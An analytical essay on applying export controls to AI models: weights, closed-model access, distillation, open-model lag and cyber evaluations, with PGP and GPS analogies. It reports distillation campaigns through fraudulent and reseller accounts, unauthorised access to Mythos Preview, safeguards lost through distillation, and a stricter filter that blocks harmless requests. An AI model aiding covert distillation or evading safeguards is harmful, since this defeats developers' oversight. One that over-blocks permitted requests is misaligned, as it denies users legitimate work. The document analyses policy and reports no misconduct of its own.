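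Chinese developers were still using American chips when DeepSeek's R1 almost matched the best American models on one popular ranking in February 2025. They had bought these chips before the rules tightened, bought weaker legal versions, or smuggled or rented them. Their success shows that the controls leaked, but it isn't safe to conclude, as some people did, that the controls had failed, because we don't know how these developers would have done on Chinese chips alone.

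The November rule could provide better evidence, because developers that rent computing abroad should lose much of it around a known date in February 2027. Researchers could then compare those developers' next models with the models of developers that rented little. This depends on the rule being enforced, which ChinaTalk doubts after President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang. BIS will also decide licence applications case by case, so it could approve enough for Chinese developers to keep most of the chips they rent now.

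## Where reasoning from physical goods fails for AI models

When a Chinese company can't buy American chips, it can smuggle them, rent them or settle for Huawei's, and officials can at least try to count the chips it gets. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the export control law that covers chips to two AI models, which are much harder to count. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the export regulations cover releasing a file or sending a set of data, but apply only awkwardly to a model that answers requests in real time.

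| What people assume about goods | Chips | Open weights | Access to a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a foreign buyer leaves more at home | True if home buyers want that chip | False | True only when serving capacity is short |
| Officials can stop the goods at a border | Often, though smugglers get some through | False | Only the developer can, if it knows who the user is |
| The buyer keeps what the seller has delivered | True | True | False |
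| Denial lasts until the buyer can make the goods | Usually for years | Denial ends on the day of release | Until the weights leak, a rival distils the model or an open model catches up |

### Withholding weights leaves nothing extra at home

Brad Carson argued for serving Americans first because the United States can't use a chip that it has sold abroad. It can still use model weights after sending them abroad. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up half a byte, as in common compressed formats, the whole model is a file of

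2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes,

which a connection of one gigabit a second can carry in about three hours. If an American developer sent a file like this to a ministry in Warsaw, no American would wait longer for an answer, because the ministry would run its copy on its own chips.

Withholding a model from foreign customers can even leave domestic customers with less, because all customers share the cost of training it. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and has 10 million paying customers, 4 million of them abroad. Covering the training takes $200 from each customer. Without the foreign customers, the other 6 million must contribute $333 each, or the developer will have less to spend on its next model. In a shortage, Nvidia can replace a lost foreign buyer with another company that is waiting for chips, but a developer with idle chips has no customers waiting to replace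 those it lost.

Refusing a model to a rival may still keep the United States ahead, depending on what else the rival can use. Hoefer describes two standards a government could apply. Under an incremental-risk standard, officials ask whether a model materially expands what an adversary could already do with other models. Anthropic used this argument to defend Fable 5 when it said that other companies' models could find the same flaws. Officials using a capability-based standard restrict a model because it has a dangerous ability, whatever else is available.

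Hoefer thinks critics underrate the capability-based standard, because no government can take back an ability once it has spread, and waiting for proof that a model is new may mean acting too late. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive, so the standard could cover almost all of them. It is also easier to apply, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do. Hoefer expects agencies to favor it for that reason, whether or not it is the better policy.

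### Users without a border

A customs inspector can open a crate of servers and compare the serial numbers with the licence. When the bank in Warsaw uses Fable 5, its question crosses the border as encrypted traffic. If the data centre is in Frankfurt, the question never enters the United States. Only the developer can refuse the question, and the developer usually knows the sender by an account, a payment card and a network address.

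A developer with 200 million users that checked nationality with 99 per cent accuracy would still misclassify 2 million of them, and it might break the law each time it served a foreigner it had mistaken for an American. In June 2026 Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it blocked all users.

Some users also hide who they are. Anthropic doesn't offer its Claude models in China, but its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes resellers that give Chinese customers access through accounts with false identities. One reseller's account passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the company quickly moved its traffic to a second group of accounts. OpenAI made a similar complaint to a House committee in February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence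 developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

Users sometimes don't know which model is answering them. Anthropic alleges that some Chinese developers secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers as training data. A European who chose a Chinese model may therefore have received an American model's answer, through a company that Anthropic refuses to serve. Export law assigns each shipment a sender, a recipient and a destination, but in this case it is hard to say who the recipient was.

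### Nobody can stockpile access

Nuclear power companies in the 1970s could survive an interruption in supply because they had years of fuel in stock. A chip buyer can similarly keep using the chips it already owns. The bank in Warsaw can save the answers Fable 5 has given it, but it can't stockpile answers to questions it hasn't asked yet. Paying in advance doesn't help either, since the developer can stop the service in minutes, so the bank's only real reserve is a different model.

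Access to a model can also get worse without ending. When Fable 5 returned in July, its stricter filter blocked harmless requests more often. A chip, by contrast, does the same work from month to month. Open weights have the same advantage, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, because the provider can't change or retire a copy that someone else holds.

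The same fact worries people who want to prevent misuse. After releasing the weights, a developer can no longer monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards on existing copies or withdraw the model. A government can permit one shipment of chips and refuse the next, and it can reconsider access to a model every day, but it can decide only once whether to allow the release of weights. A cautious government may therefore be more willing to permit access than a release, since it can correct a mistake, but this also makes access easier to interrupt.

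### How a model gets out

China set up its national semiconductor fund in 2014, and twelve years later its best AI chips are still far behind Nvidia's. A closed model can lose its advantage much sooner. The quickest way is for someone to leak the weights, because a leaked file, unlike a stolen chip, can be copied and used around the world. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, someone posted a link that let anyone download it.

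Distillation is slower and less complete than copying a model's weights. A developer that trains its model on a stronger model's answers doesn't get the stronger model's weights, so it still needs chips, engineers and a reasonably good model of its own to start from. Developers routinely distil their own large models to make cheaper ones. American companies object to rivals distilling their models secretly and against their terms of service.

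The reported scale has grown quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September Anthropic had identified further campaigns by seven Chinese developers and attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, all between May and July. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about

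3,000,000 / 3,500 ≈ 860

for each account. Few bank employees ask 860 questions a day, so volume gives a developer one way to spot distillation without checking anyone's nationality.

Outsiders haven't verified these counts, and Anthropic would gain if Washington acted against its Chinese competitors. China has rejected such allegations and promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to contain its developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Computer Weekly points out that the American companies have themselves been accused of training on other people's work without permission.

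The American government has gone further than Anthropic in its claims about distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' AI development and says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Fable 5 was available only from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Moonshot therefore had less than three weeks of access, so answers from Fable 5 probably affected only the last stage of training.

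The agencies also seem to have been careless about dates. Their list of models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out later. Later updates to DeepSeek's models may explain some of the list, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat the details with caution.

Nobody has measured how much distillation helped. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful", but Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that the company could not quantify them precisely. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington research group SCSP, accepts that benchmark scores can't show how much of the progress was Chinese engineers' own and how much came from what they took. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that distillation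 is clearly part of Kimi K3's success but nowhere near all of it. He thinks the model's size explains many of the gains, and he notes that its score lies exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models. That is good evidence against a sudden jump from Fable 5's answers, but it doesn't rule out a steady contribution from distillation, because the earlier models may have benefited too.

### How far open models trail

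Denial also ends when someone publishes a model that is just as good. Researchers measure how far an open-weight model lags by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. If an open model scores 50 in July and a closed one first scored 50 in January, the open model is six months behind.

The British AI Security Institute found that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cybersecurity in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Epoch AI gives a shorter average lag for general ability, and its *Open-weight models* has the most recent estimate for cybersecurity.

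| Open-weight model | What the testers measured | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability, American institute | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks, British institute | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks, British institute | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks, British institute | Just under 7 months |
| Best open models since January 2026 | General ability, Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
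| GLM-5.3 | Cyber ability, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

All these models are Chinese, except perhaps some in Epoch's average. The Beijing company Z.ai makes the GLM series. CAISI, the American institute, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June.

Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 a month later and started an argument about whether China's lag behind the U.S. had almost disappeared. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the model had overturned the usual estimate of six to eight months, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce). Analysts cited in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) put the gap at weeks. Mowshowitz estimated four months or more, with six as his best guess.

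Much of this disagreement depends on which tests people trust. On the general index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.5, which came out in April, and lost to Fable 5, which came out in June. By that measure it was between one and three months behind. SCSP reports scores of 158 for Kimi K3 and 163 for Fable 5 on Epoch's index. Since January an average gap of 8 points has gone with a lag of four months, so 5 points would correspond to

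5 / 8 × 4 = 2.5 months.

However, *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, uses private tests that developers can't see in advance and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Doubling the estimate gives five months, which is close to Mowshowitz's guess. The correction is rough, because private testers sometimes run open models through hosting companies that may serve them badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

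Kimi K3 was much further behind on cyberattacks. In the British and American institutes' test on 41 browser flaws, the best closed models completed about 20 attacks and Kimi K3 completed none. GLM-5.2 completed none either, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The test also gives partial credit for steps such as reaching the faulty code or crashing the program. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on this measure and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (23 July 2026).

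The institutes call these results preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from this single test, so that score is less certain than those of other models. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3, but nobody was defending the network.

The gap between models also depends on who is using them. The institutes tested the closed models with their safeguards switched off, while Kimi K3 attempted attacks despite its safeguards. A criminal with an ordinary account would still face the closed models' safeguards, so the gap would be smaller for them than the difference in scores. The lag matters more to a defender with approved access to a closed model, who would lose more by having to switch to Kimi K3.

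### Did the June order help open models?

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that denying access can't preserve an American lead and pushes customers towards Chinese models. They note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and advertised it as a model without borders. They call this and two similar announcements responses to the order. Z.ai can't have trained the model in a day, so the order affected at most the timing of the release and its advertising.

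On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. These figures may not reflect the wider market, because OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch between models, while large companies often buy directly from the model's maker or through a cloud platform. Most of the growth also came before June, and low prices may explain much of it. The British institute estimated from advertised prices that a long simulated attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

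### Serving a model still takes chips

An open model's file is non-rival, since anyone can copy it without depriving others, but running the model for many people takes a great deal of computing. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. According to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), releasing the weights would let other organisations host the model and spread it far beyond Moonshot's own infrastructure.

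Kimi K3 is also only slightly cheaper to use than GPT-5.6 Sol, averaging $0.94 per task compared with $1.04 on Artificial Analysis's general index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If the bank in Warsaw moves all its work to an open model, it still has to buy or rent chips in the same market as everyone else.

A foreign user of a closed model takes computing capacity from an American user only when both want the same chips at the same time. At nine in the morning in Warsaw, it is three in the morning in New York, when many office workers are not using AI. A Warsaw bank could then use chips that would otherwise stand idle. Fewer chips stand idle as companies give software agents long jobs to run overnight. But even then, a developer short of capacity could limit foreign customers at the busiest hours instead of cutting them off.

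### The dispute over Mythos Preview in April 2026

The clearest case of reasoning about a model as a scarce good came in early April, two months before the June order, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line as Mythos 5. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure and the National Security Agency. It wanted to add roughly 70 more.

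The Wall Street Journal reported on 29 April that the White House opposed this plan, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) and Political Wire's *White House Opposes Plan to Expand Access to Mythos* (2026). Bloomberg confirmed the report through an unnamed administration official. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own work. David Sacks and others believed that the company had less computing power than its competitors. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

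Anthropic disagreed. "Compute is not a constraint", a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, adding that the company was discussing with the government how to bring in more organisations.

The government's worry makes sense if the capacity for Mythos Preview was fixed. If 50 organisations share it equally, each gets 2 per cent. If 120 share it, each gets

1 / 120 ≈ 0.83 per cent,

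so the National Security Agency would lose more than half of its share. But Anthropic also had chips running its other models for the public, and it could have moved some of them to Mythos Preview. In that case, ordinary customers would have borne the shortage. Both sides may therefore have been right, because a company can be short of chips overall and still have enough for 70 more organisations if it gives them priority.

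Both sides also had reasons to describe the situation as they did. Anthropic was considering a large funding round and would not have wanted to look short of capacity. Officials who wanted to limit the model for security reasons may have welcomed a second argument for doing so. Data on how long government users waited for results would have been better evidence than either side's statement. Six weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public, which suggests it had plenty of capacity by then, though it may have added some of that capacity since April.

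If slow service was the real problem, the government could have asked for a guaranteed share of the capacity and let the other organisations use the rest. More chips for Anthropic would not have resolved the security objection. No export law was involved, so American organisations on the waiting list had no more right to the model than foreign ones. But the argument about capacity could easily support a rule that serves Americans first. An ally that relies on a closed model should therefore ask how much spare capacity the developer has, as it would ask about stocks of grain or fuel.

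### Encryption software in the 1990s

The United States had already tried to restrict a good that people could copy freely. Until 1996 it treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a license to export it, and companies often sold foreigners a weaker version with a 40-bit key. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one message in eight days by trying possible keys on about 120 workstations.

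Strong encryption spread abroad despite American export controls. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote the encryption program PGP in 1991, other people put it on the internet, and copies soon reached other countries. Customs investigated him for three years and dropped the case. The rules did not restrict printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned a later edition in 1997 and rebuilt the program. Foreign companies also wrote their own software from published mathematics. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained that the rules reduced their sales without stopping the spread of encryption, and in January 2000 the government allowed them to export most consumer encryption to nearly every country.

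Copying did much to defeat the controls, but it would not have been enough without foreign programmers and American lobbyists. While they lasted, the controls left many ordinary users abroad with the weak versions. The weak keys later made Americans less secure too. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make many browsers and websites fall back on them.

This history is a good guide to open-weight models but a poorer one to closed models. A copy of PGP was as good as the original and ran on any home computer, whereas a distilled model is usually worse than the model it was distilled from, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors for Kimi K3. A government that can't stop a model's files from spreading can still limit how many people run the model well, as long as it controls the chips.

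### Europe's second set of satellites

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is closer to model access than physical goods are, since the supplier runs the service and can degrade or stop it. The United States degraded the civilian signal until May 2000, which could make positions wrong by up to about 100 metres. In 2007 it announced that it would stop buying satellites able to do this. By then Europe had committed to Galileo, which began its first services in December 2016 after about 17 years and roughly €10 billion.

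Europe spent this money on a substitute for GPS, which was free and which Europe's use did not deplete. A buyer may therefore want a substitute even when there is no shortage, because it worries that the supplier could stop the service. The United States still kept some power over Galileo. It objected that Galileo's planned signals would overlap with a new military GPS signal, and in 2004 the two sides agreed to separate them so that American forces could jam Galileo in a war zone without jamming their own signal.

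A similar problem could arise with models. The three American agencies advise developers to "subtly alter responses" for customers they suspect of distillation. This would make the stolen answers less useful, but a developer could suspect the wrong customer. A wrongly suspected bank might never notice that its answers had become slightly worse, whereas pilots and surveyors knew that the GPS signal was inaccurate.

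Europe built Galileo as its own alternative to GPS, but doing the same for AI would cost more. A navigation system does much the same job for decades, while a model falls behind the leaders within months, so Europe would have to keep paying for new ones. A backup model would also be harder to switch to. Phones can use GPS and Galileo signals at the same time, so when Galileo failed for several days in July 2019, their receivers relied on GPS and most users noticed nothing. A company that changes its AI model usually has to test its software again because a different model gives different answers.

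### The case that closed models are easier to withhold than chips

A closed model is arguably easier to control than a shipment of chips, although Graylin and Rosenwasser write that a commercial model is unlike enriched uranium, which a government can physically contain. Chips leave the seller's control in large shipments, and a smuggler needs only a company that will lie about where they are going. After four years of chip controls, the American government still doesn't know where many of Nvidia's chips are. The weights of a closed model stay in data centres that the developer chooses. The developer can record every request, refuse a single user in the middle of a task, and cut off access worldwide in an evening, as Anthropic did in June.

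Limiting a model to vetted users may also prevent distillation. Anthropic says that all the distillation campaigns it found targeted models available to the public, and that it saw no attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. The July test suggests that, three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the best open model still could not turn software flaws into complete attacks.

But Anthropic can report only what it noticed. The Next Web writes that a small group from a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had also used Mythos, though Anthropic says the government never raised this with the company.

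The public version of a model may also leak some of the restricted version's abilities, since the two can share an underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do. According to Anthropic's own research, a developer that distils a frontier model can gain dangerous abilities even when the answers it collects contain little about dangerous subjects, and the safeguards do not carry over. Blocking requests about cyberattacks would then offer only partial protection. Kimi K3 is some evidence that blocking still helps, since it completed no attacks in the browser test even though Moonshot had allegedly trained it on Fable 5's answers.

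A closed model is therefore easiest to withhold when very few people may use it. But fees from 50 organisations are unlikely to cover training costs of billions of dollars, and each additional customer gives a distiller another possible way to get the model's outputs. A chipmaker has less of this problem, because selling a chip to a company in Virginia doesn't help a company in Shanghai unless someone moves the chip or rents it out.

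Even a few months without access to a model can matter a great deal in cybersecurity. The British institute treats the lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get an open model of similar ability. If the bank in Warsaw has no access to the closed model, it gets a tool strong enough to find those flaws only when its attackers do.
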